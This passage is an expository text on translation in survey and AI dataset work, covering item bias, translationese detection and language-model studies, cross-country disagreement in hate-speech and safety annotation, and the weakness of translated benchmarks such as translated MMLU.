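Survey researchers also had trouble with the English word "fair", but in a different sense from the one Wierzbicka discussed. American health surveys often ask people to rate their own health, with "fair" as the option between "good" and "poor". The usual Spanish translation is *regular*. Viruell-Fuentes and colleagues (2011) found in *Language of Interview, Self-Rated Health, and the Other Latino Health Puzzle* that respondents interviewed in Spanish were more likely to rate their health as fair or poor. Adjusting for the language of the interview substantially reduced the gap between Latino and White Americans. But people who choose a Spanish interview may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the translation was responsible.

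Gabriel Sanchez therefore assigned the wording at random, so that half of the Spanish-speaking respondents heard "fair" translated as *regular* and half heard *más o menos* ("more or less"). Latino Decisions' *Language Translation and Latino Health Outcomes* reports that 37% chose *regular* when it was offered, while 30% chose *más o menos*. The survey had about 600 Spanish-speaking respondents (Sanchez and Vargas, 2016, *Language bias and self-rated health status among the Latino population*). With about 300 people in each half, the seven-point gap could be partly due to chance.

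Lee and colleagues (2019) provide stronger evidence in *Impact of the terms "regular" or "pasable" as Spanish translation for "fair"*. They ran a similar experiment in three surveys with a total of 3,261 Latino adults, using *pasable* ("passable") as the alternative. Respondents reported better health with *pasable*, and the gap between Latino and White respondents shrank after adjustment for other influences on health. Their answers also distinguished more clearly between people who differed on objective measures, such as how often they saw a doctor. This finding is the most useful because a new wording could raise everyone's rating without making it more accurate.

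Survey results also depend on who translates the questionnaire. For *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties of Surveys*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists each translate the same English questionnaire into German. Around 250 people answered each of the 32 versions. Average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. When translators corrected a machine draft instead of starting from scratch, the results were closer to one another and to those from the official translation. But machine errors that the translators missed biased the results systematically. Agreement between several corrected machine translations is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent translations.

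### Three kinds of bias

Cross-cultural psychologists call a systematic difference in scores "bias" when it does not reflect a difference in what the researchers want to measure. They distinguish three kinds of bias by source.

Construct bias arises when a concept differs between cultures. He and van de Vijver give the example of filial piety. In most cultures it includes loving and respecting one's parents, but in China it also includes obedience and a much broader responsibility for them. Method bias comes from the sample, the format or the way researchers administer the questionnaire. People in some groups, for example, tend to agree with statements whatever they are about. Item bias affects a single question, either because it is poorly translated or because its content suits one group better.

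Even a perfect translation can have item bias. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (2004), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, imagine a geography test that asks Polish and Japanese pupils for the capital of Poland. Polish pupils will do better on this item than Japanese pupils who know just as much geography overall.

Researchers test for such problems by asking whether a questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in each group. A simple model of one person's answer to one item is:

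answer = *a* + *b* × trait + error

Here *b* is how much the answer rises with the trait, and *a* is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. Invariance has three levels:

- **Construct (or configural) invariance:** the same items reflect the same trait in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** *b* is also equal. Researchers can compare differences within each group, but not the groups' averages. The Celsius and Kelvin scales are related like this, because a rise of ten degrees is the same on both but their zeros differ.
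- **Scalar invariance:** *a* is equal too, so researchers can compare averages directly.

If *depressiv* lowers *a* by half a point on a five-point scale, Germans will appear half a point less depressed on that item than English speakers in the same mood.

### Differential item functioning in numbers

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the statistical sign of item bias. An item shows DIF if people from two groups who have the same level of the trait being measured have different chances of giving a particular answer.

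The translation company cApStAn gives an example of a correct translation that spoils a question. "How many sides does a hexagon have?" becomes much easier in a language whose word for hexagon means "six-sided figure". German comes close with *Sechseck*, which means "six-corner". Suppose 200 English-speaking and 200 German-speaking pupils take a 20-item geometry test that includes this question. A researcher sorts them by their scores on the other 19 items and counts the correct answers to the hexagon question. The numbers are invented.

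| Score on the other 19 items | Pupils in each group | English speakers correct | German speakers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| High | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 175 (87.5%) |

The two groups have the same number of high and low scorers, yet the German speakers do much better on this item in both rows. Combining the rows with the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, a standard method, shows that their odds of answering correctly are about nine times the other group's. The item adds almost 0.4 points to their average total score, although they know no more geometry.

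A difference in overall percentages does not by itself show DIF. Suppose German speakers had the same success rates as English speakers, 30% among low scorers and 70% among high scorers, but 150 of the 200 German speakers were high scorers. They would give 120 correct answers, or 60%, compared with 50% for the English speakers. That gap would reflect ability, and the item would be fair.

Differential item functioning (DIF) statistics test each item by comparing respondents who have equal scores on the other items. If a translator has made every item slightly harder, those matching scores are wrong too, and no single item stands out. They therefore detect a few bad items much better than a flaw that runs through the whole translation.

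The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Three apply before translation begins, and one of these is to check that the concept being measured overlaps enough between the populations. Five cover development, including a pilot study, and four cover confirmation, which includes statistical evidence on constructs, methods and items. The other six cover administration, scoring and documentation.

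### The same item or the right item

Using identical items everywhere makes results easier to compare, but different items are often better for local validity, which means measuring the right thing in a particular place. He and van de Vijver accept that the two goals can be incompatible. To compare filial piety across cultures, they would ask only about the parts that all the cultures recognize, and would acknowledge that the questionnaire covers the Chinese concept incompletely.

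Researchers can compromise by keeping some items the same in both versions and letting others differ. If the versions share enough unbiased items, statistical models can use them to place scores on a common scale, but this link becomes less reliable as the number of local items grows. A U.S. Census Bureau (2007) study found that some survey researchers wanted equivalence of stimulus, where everyone gets the same question, while others wanted equivalence of effect. This dispute resembles the one over Nida's two kinds of equivalence.

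### What dataset builders can use

A training dataset isn't used to score countries, so its builder has much less reason to keep items identical across languages. The question about Poland's capital is a poor item for comparing Polish and Japanese pupils but a good one for teaching a model geography. Deleting every item that works differently in two languages would remove much of the local knowledge that builders want to add. Decentering has a similar drawback, since a request that suits every country is unlikely to mention Thanksgiving or the New Yam festival. Convergence suits training data better, because builders can collect requests separately in each language and then translate the useful ones into the others.

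Dataset builders should also tolerate fewer wording errors than survey researchers can. A clumsily worded item may not change a survey's average, but a model trained on that item learns the clumsy wording.

Dataset builders can use the team procedure too, but it takes too much work to apply to every item. Two translators and a reviewer can discuss a short text that governs many items, such as a rubric, a translation brief or a set of templates, but not tens of thousands of requests. Builders can also decenter a rubric. If "fair" needs a paraphrase in Hindi, they can put the same paraphrase in the English rubric, so that both groups of annotators work from the same criterion.

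Comparability matters again when builders compare models on translated tests or reuse labels across languages. Reusing a label assumes that it still holds after translation, and builders could check this with the logic of differential item functioning. They would first confirm that the two groups of annotators agree on pairs where one answer is plainly wrong, then look for other pairs on which the groups diverge. Builders could not tell from the statistics alone whether a bad translation or a real difference in preference was responsible, so they would also need to ask annotators for their reasons. They would then correct the bad translations and relabel the pairs on which preferences really differ.

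## The traces that translation leaves in text

Survey researchers judge a translated question by how people answer it. Linguists can also find signs of translation in the text itself, often without seeing the original.

### Translationese

In 1986 the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam described how novels translated from English into Swedish differ from novels originally written in Swedish. English speakers often attach an adjective to a nearly empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can keep that pattern and write *en fånig sak hände*, but *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") is more natural Swedish. Such patterns are more frequent in translations than in original Swedish. Gellerstam called these traces translationese and did not regard them as a sign of bad translation.

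*Translationese* (Wintner, 2016) summarizes two laws, proposed by the translation theorist Gideon Toury, that would explain such traces. Under the law of interference, traces of the source text remain in the translation. Under the law of growing standardization, translators also move the text towards what is already normal in the target language.

In 1993 Mona Baker argued that translations share some features whichever languages are involved, so interference cannot explain them. Researchers call these features translation universals and have proposed three main ones. In simplification, translators use a smaller vocabulary and plainer sentences. In explicitation, they spell out what the original left implicit, for example by adding "therefore" or writing "the man" for "he". In normalization, which is close to Toury's standardization, they overuse whatever is most typical of the target language.

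Taken together, these proposals are hard to refute, because translated Swedish that resembles English supports interference, while translated Swedish that is more typically Swedish than Swedish originals supports normalization. To test the universals fairly, researchers have to check whether the same features recur in translations from many languages.

### How a program recognizes a translation

Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, ran such a test on speeches from the European Parliament. They compared original English speeches with English translations from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Their classifier worked as follows:

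1. They cut the speeches into chunks of just under 2,000 words.
2. In each chunk they counted 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore", which do mostly grammatical work. Ignoring all other words kept the classifier from relying on subject matter, such as mentions of Helsinki.
3. A training program gave each function word a weight, positive if the word pointed to a translation and negative if it pointed to an original. The score of a chunk is *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₃₀₀*f*₃₀₀ plus a constant, where *f* is a word's frequency and *w* its weight. A score above zero means "translated".
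4. They tested the classifier on chunks that had played no part in the training.

A classifier using counts from each chunk of text sorted 96.7% of the chunks correctly into translations and originals, against 50% for guessing. A second classifier used the same counts to identify the source language of each translated chunk and was right 92.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It confused French, Italian and Spanish with one another much more often than it confused any of them with Finnish.

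The method needs a lot of text because word frequencies are unreliable in something as short as a single request. A dataset builder could use it to compare ten thousand translated items with ten thousand native ones, but not to identify individual translations that are stilted.

### Whether the universals hold

Translationese varies with the source language. Koppel and Ordan found that a classifier trained on translations from one language worked well on translations from another only when the two languages were related. Accuracy was 85% to 92% when they trained on one Romance language and tested on another, but 56% to 62% when either language was Finnish, apart from one unexplained result of 81%. Some signs of translation even reversed, with the word "me" indicating an original in the Finnish material and a translation in the German material.

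But some traces were general. When the researchers kept only the 20 words that best separated translations from originals overall, accuracy rose above 80% even in the Finnish cases. They also examined newspaper articles translated into English from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. The table shows the ratio of each word's frequency in translated English to its frequency in original English.

| Word | Parliamentary speeches | Newspaper articles |
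|---|---|---|
| the | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| also | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| therefore | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| moreover | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| indeed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| actually | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The results for "therefore" and "also" fit explicitation, since translators seem to add links between sentences. "Moreover" and "indeed" show no consistent pattern, although both are rare in the newspapers. Pronouns were less frequent in the translated speeches, but in the newspapers this was clearly true only of "he" and "his". Even a consistent difference can be ambiguous, because replacing "he" with "the man" could count as explicitation or as simplification.

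Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) compared different signs that a text is a translation by training a separate classifier on each. The classifier based on average sentence length, a sign of simplification, identified translations with 65% accuracy, and the one based on variety of vocabulary reached 72%. The one based on sequences of three parts of speech, such as article–adjective–noun, reached 98%. Researchers usually treat those sequences as a sign of interference, because they can carry over the source's grammar.

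Interference therefore has the stronger support. Some features do recur in translations from eight quite different languages, but all of these translations are into English, and a universal feature of translation would have to appear in other target languages too. The dispute matters less to dataset builders than to linguists because most builders translate from English. Interference from English will shift their Hindi or Swedish data in a consistent way that a model can easily learn.

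### What models pick up from translated text

In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) tested whether these traces carry over to models trained on translated text. Kunz trained small English language models, each with 125 million parameters, on web pages that a larger model had translated into English from one of 24 languages, and trained other models of the same size on pages originally written in English.

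One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely next words. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15 on English web pages, while those trained on translations scored between 21 and 26. That comparison favours the native model, because its training text came from the same collection as the test pages. On news text from another source the gap was smaller, with the native model at 11.8 and the best model trained on translations at 13.3.

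Kunz also gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often they assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model did so in about 75% of pairs. Models trained on translations ranged from 69% for Javanese to 74% for Swedish. With a tenth as much text, neither kind of model was consistently better.

Models trained on translations from languages with English-like syntax generally did better on grammar, although the model trained on translations from Tamil came second. The quality of the translation system strongly predicted a model's perplexity but not its grammar performance, so a better system may not remove every trace of translation. The source language was still detectable after training. Models tended to predict translations from another language better when the two source languages had similar syntax,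 but the correlation was weak, at about −0.25.

The web pages differed in subject as well as source language, so Kunz could not fully separate the effect of translation from the effect of content. Dataset builders usually translate out of English, which is harder for most systems than translating into it, so their data may contain stronger traces of translation. Much larger models might be more or less sensitive to these traces.

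### Swedish sentence pairs

*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) offers a more direct test, in the direction that dataset builders translate, from English. It uses 600 lines of English film and television dialogue that an older translation system had turned into awkward Swedish. A native speaker wrote a more idiomatic Swedish version of each line. The researchers then checked which version 16 language models gave a higher probability, averaging the log probability over the words of each sentence because longer sentences would otherwise almost always score lower.

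Without the English line, the models favoured the idiomatic version in 46% to 58% of pairs. Nine of the 16 models fell below half, but most were close to 50%, which suggests indifference more than a preference for translationese. When the prompt contained the English line and asked for a translation, the range fell to between 32% and 49%. Adding earlier lines of dialogue helped, and the best model reached 57%.

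Three of the better models usually rejected translations with missing words or faulty grammar. They rejected word-for-word translations much less often, and chose them in 54% to 71% of cases when also given the English line. Builders who use a model to choose between candidate translations may therefore filter out incomplete or ungrammatical sentences but keep stilted ones.

The test does not measure how often models would produce translationese, because the annotator deliberately chose lines that showed it. It also depends on one person's idea of good Swedish. And an idiomatic phrase may contain a rare word, which lowers the phrase's probability even in a model that has learned the idiom.

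Translations from newer systems need less correction. The researchers also had GPT-5 translate the lines, and an annotator judged its version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The human version was better in the remaining cases, roughly half, but the sample was chosen to be difficult.

### Translationese without a translation

An answer that a model writes directly in the target language may still read like a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on parliamentary speeches by native speakers and on human translations. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to continue a speech in the target language from its opening sentence.

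The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. For Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. To check whether the classifiers were just reacting to machine-written prose, the researchers ran the same test in English. With speeches limited to confirmed native speakers, the test labelled almost none of the models' English as translated, but still a noticeably higher share of their German.

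The traces were mostly in common words. German speakers use *auch* ("also") more often than translators into German do, and the models' rate was closer to the translators'. The models did avoid *äußerst* ("extremely"), a rarer word that marks a text as translated. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences removes the oddities that people notice and leaves the subtler ones.

A small test with human readers seems to support this, since a native speaker labelled none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. But that speaker, one of the paper's authors, read single sentences, while the classifier was given chunks of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A reader given that much text might have noticed more.

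Greek and Pashto output looked less translated than German or Spanish output, although models have seen far less Greek and Pashto text. This is possibly because less of that text was translated from English. The models might also work partly in English internally and convert the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The opening sentences came from English speeches and were apparently machine-translated, which may have made the models' output seem more translated. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

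Measurements like these can show that a model's prose has the same statistical patterns as translated text. They don't show whether users notice or mind, whether an answer is correct, or whether a refusal holds, since a refusal can be stilted and still hold. A model's score for a prewritten sentence also doesn't show what the model would write itself. Only training experiments, such as fine-tuning on translated and native instructions, can show how the data changes behaviour.

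### Which content suffers most

Researchers have asked readers to judge translations, because word counts cannot show which passages a translator gets wrong. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language, all living in the relevant region, rated the results from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (nearly perfect). The models often translated "Will you brie mine?", the heading of a Valentine's Day email, as "be my cheese".

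| Type of phrase | Number of phrases | Average rating out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | 1.45 |

The gap between idioms and puns was not statistically significant, but both scored clearly lower than holidays and cultural concepts. The low score for puns fits the exception Jakobson made for them. Models also left idioms in English more often than any other type of phrase, and the averages exclude those cases.

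Holidays scored high, but references specific to one society might score much lower. Two of the four holiday phrases refer to New Year's Eve and one to Valentine's Day, which people celebrate in many countries. Only Labor Day is specifically North American, and Thanksgiving does not appear. The cultural concepts include "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which most readers would not find foreign.

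All of the researchers are affiliated with Appen, which sells human-labelled data and could benefit from evidence that models need more of it. They have published their materials, so others can repeat the study. The raters agreed only moderately, and least of all about puns. Average scores for whole emails ranged from 1.09 to 2.10, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

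*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order of difficulty in sentences from classic novels such as *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*, across 12 translation directions. On a seven-point scale for conveying the intended meaning, geographical and ecological terms averaged 5.03, while expressions whose meaning can't be worked out from their individual words averaged 4.39. An LLM judge gave these scores, and its rankings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

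Yuan and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions about the right translation of cultural terms. Models that picked the right option still sometimes translated the same term badly in a sentence. Testing a model's cultural knowledge is therefore not enough to show that it will translate a dataset well.

### Three losses that need different repairs

Researchers often use "translationese" or "translation quality" to cover three separate problems. A translation can sound unnatural, get the meaning wrong, or be accurate but deal with a subject that does not concern its new readers.

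| What goes wrong | Example | Who can spot it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural style | "Your gift" becomes *din gåva*, which is too formal in Swedish for a casual present | A native speaker reading only the translation | Reword it |
| Wrong meaning | "This dope watch" becomes Swedish for "this drug watch" | Someone who can read both versions | Translate it again |
| Irrelevant content | A September beach email for Labor Day goes to Brazil, where the holiday is on 1 May | Someone who knows what local people need | Adapt or replace the item |

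Any of these can occur alone. The Spanish question about a full-time job, for example, reads naturally and suits its readers, but its meaning is wrong.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4o to write naturally for its new readers, its average score for naturalness rose from 4.61 to 4.94, but its average score for fidelity to the content fell from 5.10 to 4.94. The average of the two scores rose slightly, so a builder who looked only at that figure would have missed the loss of meaning.

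Classifiers based on function words mainly detect unnatural style. They ignore subject matter by design, so a translated dataset about American life could pass if its wording were natural enough. Better translation does not solve this. Kunz found that English text translated from Telugu web pages mentioned people's names nearly twice as often as a sample of native English text of the same size. The Telugu pages kept their own subjects after translation, as an English dataset would.

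## How people in different societies judge the same text

Even a flawless translation can have the wrong label, because its readers may judge the content differently from readers of the original. Researchers test for this by giving identical texts to people in several countries. The results are easy to misread because people within one country also disagree. Only a difference between countries is a reason to collect new labels for each language. If Indians disagree among themselves about as much as they disagree with Americans, a dataset builder needs more annotators per item, wherever they live.

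Small panels can make two countries look more different than they are. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries would call a certain post hateful. If a dataset builder asks five people in each country and takes the majority view, the two panels will reach opposite verdicts about 43% of the time.

### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) compared countries without translating anything in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts, by taking 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and gathering 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of those four countries and the United States read the United Nations definition of hate speech, then marked every post as hate or non-hate. The majority view in each country became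 that country's label for the post.

All five countries gave the same label to 56% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. The researchers then repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 annotations of each post, ignoring nationality. Those groups agreed on about 81% of posts.

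Country therefore accounts for only about two points of disagreement on average. The gap is too consistent to be chance, but most of the disagreement would appear between any two panels of five. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the random groups mix nationalities and two panels from the same country might agree more often. The difference between countries is clearer for Singapore and South Africa, whose panels agreed with each other seven points less than the random groups did.

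Even that difference may not be entirely cultural. Lee and colleagues used one platform to recruit Singaporeans, another for Americans and a third for everyone else. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found that safety ratings of chatbot conversations differed between annotation platforms as well as between regions.

The national panels agreed less often about the newly gathered local posts (76%) than about the mostly American ones (80%). Some of these disagreements probably reflect differences in knowledge more than in values. One British post used "pikey", a slur for Travellers. The Australian panel labelled it non-hate, while the other four labelled it hate. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors such as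 annotators' opinions on divisive topics. They inferred these reasons from the posts, without asking the annotators.

### Offensive comments and unsafe conversations

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across regions.

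Knowing that two people live in the same region therefore barely helps predict whether they will agree on a comment. The figures are low partly because the researchers chose half the comments for having divided earlier annotators. In most regions, people still agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement within one of the six groups reached 0.18, higher than in any region, but in another it was only 0.07.

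The majority view sometimes differed between regions. Most raters in Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. Differences in values seem unlikely to explain this division, and with so few ratings per region, it could be due to chance.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For the first, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. For the second, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers later excluded 19 of the raters for careless work.

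The part rated only by Americans shows how much people in one country can differ. On the same agreement scale, *GRASP* (2023) reports 0.24 among Latina women, 0.22 among White men and 0.07 among Asian women. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". These groups had only 9 to 12 members, so the figures are rough.

### How much of the disagreement follows borders

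The best comparison across datasets comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Their search turned up 1,062 records, but only eight datasets included both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They placed the raters in cultural zones, groups of countries with similar values and history, and started from a simple model of each rating:

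rating = overall average + rater's harshness + item's severity + error

They then added cultural zone to the model and measured how much of the variation in harshness it explained. In a separate model, they did the same with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

| Dataset | Variation in harshness linked to cultural zone | Linked to age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (India and US) | 7.6% | 7.4% |
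| D3CODE | 5.2% | 0.8% (ethnicity not recorded) |
| CREHate | 0.4% | 5.6% |

In all three datasets, more than 90% of the variation in harshness is among people from the same zone. This fits the title of an earlier study by Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*.

Two societies could be equally harsh overall and still object to different things, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items. They divided countries into four groups using two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe to most people in one group and safe to the others. A stricter threshold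 reduced this to about 3%.

Some of those items were probably counted by chance, since an item could count if two of three raters in one group called it unsafe and none of the three in each other group did. But even 3% is a lot of wrong labels in a large safety dataset, and relabelling everything to find them would be expensive.

Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably predict how each group would judge an item. A small fine-tuned model did somewhat better at separating disputed items from those every group considered safe. It scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, but flagging every item as disputed would have scored about 0.67. Builders would still have to send a large share of items to human annotators.

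### Preferences in five countries

Preferences between harmless answers are partly a matter of taste, so they might vary more across countries than judgments of hate speech do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and chose among four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The other three were written to reflect contrasting values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. Professional translators produced the versions in other languages.

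People's preferred values varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern was similar because the requests were so ordinary. The survey questions that separate societies most clearly are about matters such as God and abortion. The result is encouraging for label transfer in preference pairs about everyday tasks.

But the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the two groups differed in which answers they chose. The Indian figure is closer to the 25% that random choice would produce, so part of the gap may be because Indian participants chose less carefully. The researchers also left some requests untranslated, such as one about the SAT, an American university admissions test, because they didn't suit other cultures.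 Preferences might have differed more on requests of that kind.

The team later released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so the data show how much people disagree about them.

The researchers told a model to write several answers at once that reflected diverse values. They had found that 21 models gave very similar answers by default, mostly secular and focused on self-expression. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and both candidate answers are secular, an annotator who would prefer religious consolation cannot show it. Annotators in two countries may therefore agree on a translated pair only because it lacks the answer that one of them wanted.

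### Judging in a second language

Many D3CODE raters were probably reading in a second language, which could affect their judgments even if they understood every word. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man to his death in front of it. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that people were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read such dilemmas in a foreign language. The researchers suggested that a foreign language provokes less emotion.

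Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the foreign language effect in the footbridge dilemma but not in the version where a person diverts the trolley without touching anyone. Using a foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas, so weaker emotions could not explain the difference. In further scenarios, the language affected judgments when an act broke a social or moral norm. They proposed that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language. This would matter for safety annotation, since raters often judge whether a text breaks a norm.

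Later evidence makes the effect look small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of moral-dilemma research, cites a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a "small" effect. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age. Comprehension may matter more, as Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) suggest in the subtitle of *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, a study of Russian speakers reading English.

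None of these experiments asked people to label hate speech or compare chatbot answers, so the size of the effect on annotation is unknown. Dataset builders probably have more reason to worry that annotators will miss sarcasm or not recognize slurs, and annotators may not report such problems. In D3CODE, raters in North America said they did not understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% for raters in the region that includes China.

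Dataset builders can avoid the problem by having people judge translations in their own language. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), researchers produced 300 memes in five languages and hired annotators in five countries to label them in their native language. But with translated text, a mistranslation could again look like a cultural difference, so the researchers had native speakers check the translations in two rounds.

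### Whose judgment should fix a safety label

Even a clear difference between countries would not determine which label a dataset should use. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation rules need not change for a group just because it finds more or less content offensive. Its builders could follow local judgment, a universal standard or the developer's own policy.

People judging text from their own society have the advantage of knowing which words are slurs and which rumours have led to violence. They also bear the consequences when a filter gets it wrong. They may reasonably object to rules written elsewhere, since a supposedly neutral standard may be the one its writers grew up with. *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (2020), which tested ten social media posts, found that views of hate speech differed between the United States and Europe and also within Europe.

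The case for a universal standard is that people's rights should not depend on their neighbours' approval. One CREHate post congratulated Uganda on "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from countries with secular and self-expression values called it hateful, but only one of five from countries with secular and survival values did. If labels followed the second group's judgment, the post would count as acceptable in the places where gay people may most need protection. A universal standard can also permit more than local opinion does. All five raters from one traditional group found a comment attacking the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from a secular group did. A standard that protects criticism of institutions would allow the comment everywhere.

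Developers are responsible for what their products say, and they can apply a written policy consistently and let others criticize it in public. Their specialists may also recognize dangers that the public misses. In the American part of DICES, the company's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe". The DICES questions also covered political positions and the promotion of brands. A developer can decide that its chatbot shouldn't endorse a political party, even if local users don't mind and human rights law protects people who express the same opinion. However, a company may write its policy to protect its reputation, and users in other countries have little say in it.

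All three approaches need local annotators, because nobody can apply a standard to a text without knowing what the text means to its readers. Judging the "pikey" post requires someone who knows the word, no matter who wrote the rule. When people understand a text the same way and still disagree, a local vote records opinion but does not show that the majority is right, and with five annotators it may not even record local opinion reliably.

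Dataset builders can ask local annotators what a text means and how the people it targets would take it, then apply a written safety standard as a separate step. If the standard changes, they can revise the labels without consulting the annotators again. When the choice is between two harmless answers, such as two notes declining a wedding invitation, local taste should usually decide which is better, because the aim is to please the people who will read the answer.

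## Translated tests compared with locally written ones

Researchers who compare a model trained on translated items with one trained on native items have to give both models the same test. If that test is also translated from English, it can miss the faults of the translated training data, because the test and the training data leave out the same things.

Suppose a developer trains two Igbo models, one on translated English instructions and one on instructions that Igbo speakers wrote. On a translated English test, each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On 100 questions that Igbo speakers wrote about their own society, the first model gets 40 right and the second 65. In this invented example, a developer who had only the translated test would conclude that the translated instructions worked as well as the locally written ones. A question about the New Yam festival is missing from both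 the translated training data and the translated test because no English speaker asked it.

Tests can also miss errors in wording. If the same system translates "this dope watch" as "this drug watch" in both the training data and the test, the model won't lose points for the mistake. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models trained on translated data adapted to the quirks of translation and then scored too well on tests with the same quirks. In training experiments by Chen and colleagues, native instructions looked better than translated ones on some kinds of test but not others. So it helps to know what a test can detect before relying on a training experiment that uses it.

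### A Chinese exam and a translated American one

MMLU is an English multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and developers often use translations of it to evaluate models in other languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two Chinese translations of MMLU with CMMLU, a similar test of questions from Chinese exams.

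The comparison is part of a review of 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in languages other than English. About 61% of the benchmarks involved no translation, and human translators produced another 13%. But several of the most widely used are translations.

Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their scores on each test. They compared these rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

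| Test in Chinese | Where the questions come from | Correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translated from English | 0.86 |
| ARC (science) | Google Translate | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exam subjects) | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU (exam subjects) | Human translators | 0.49 |
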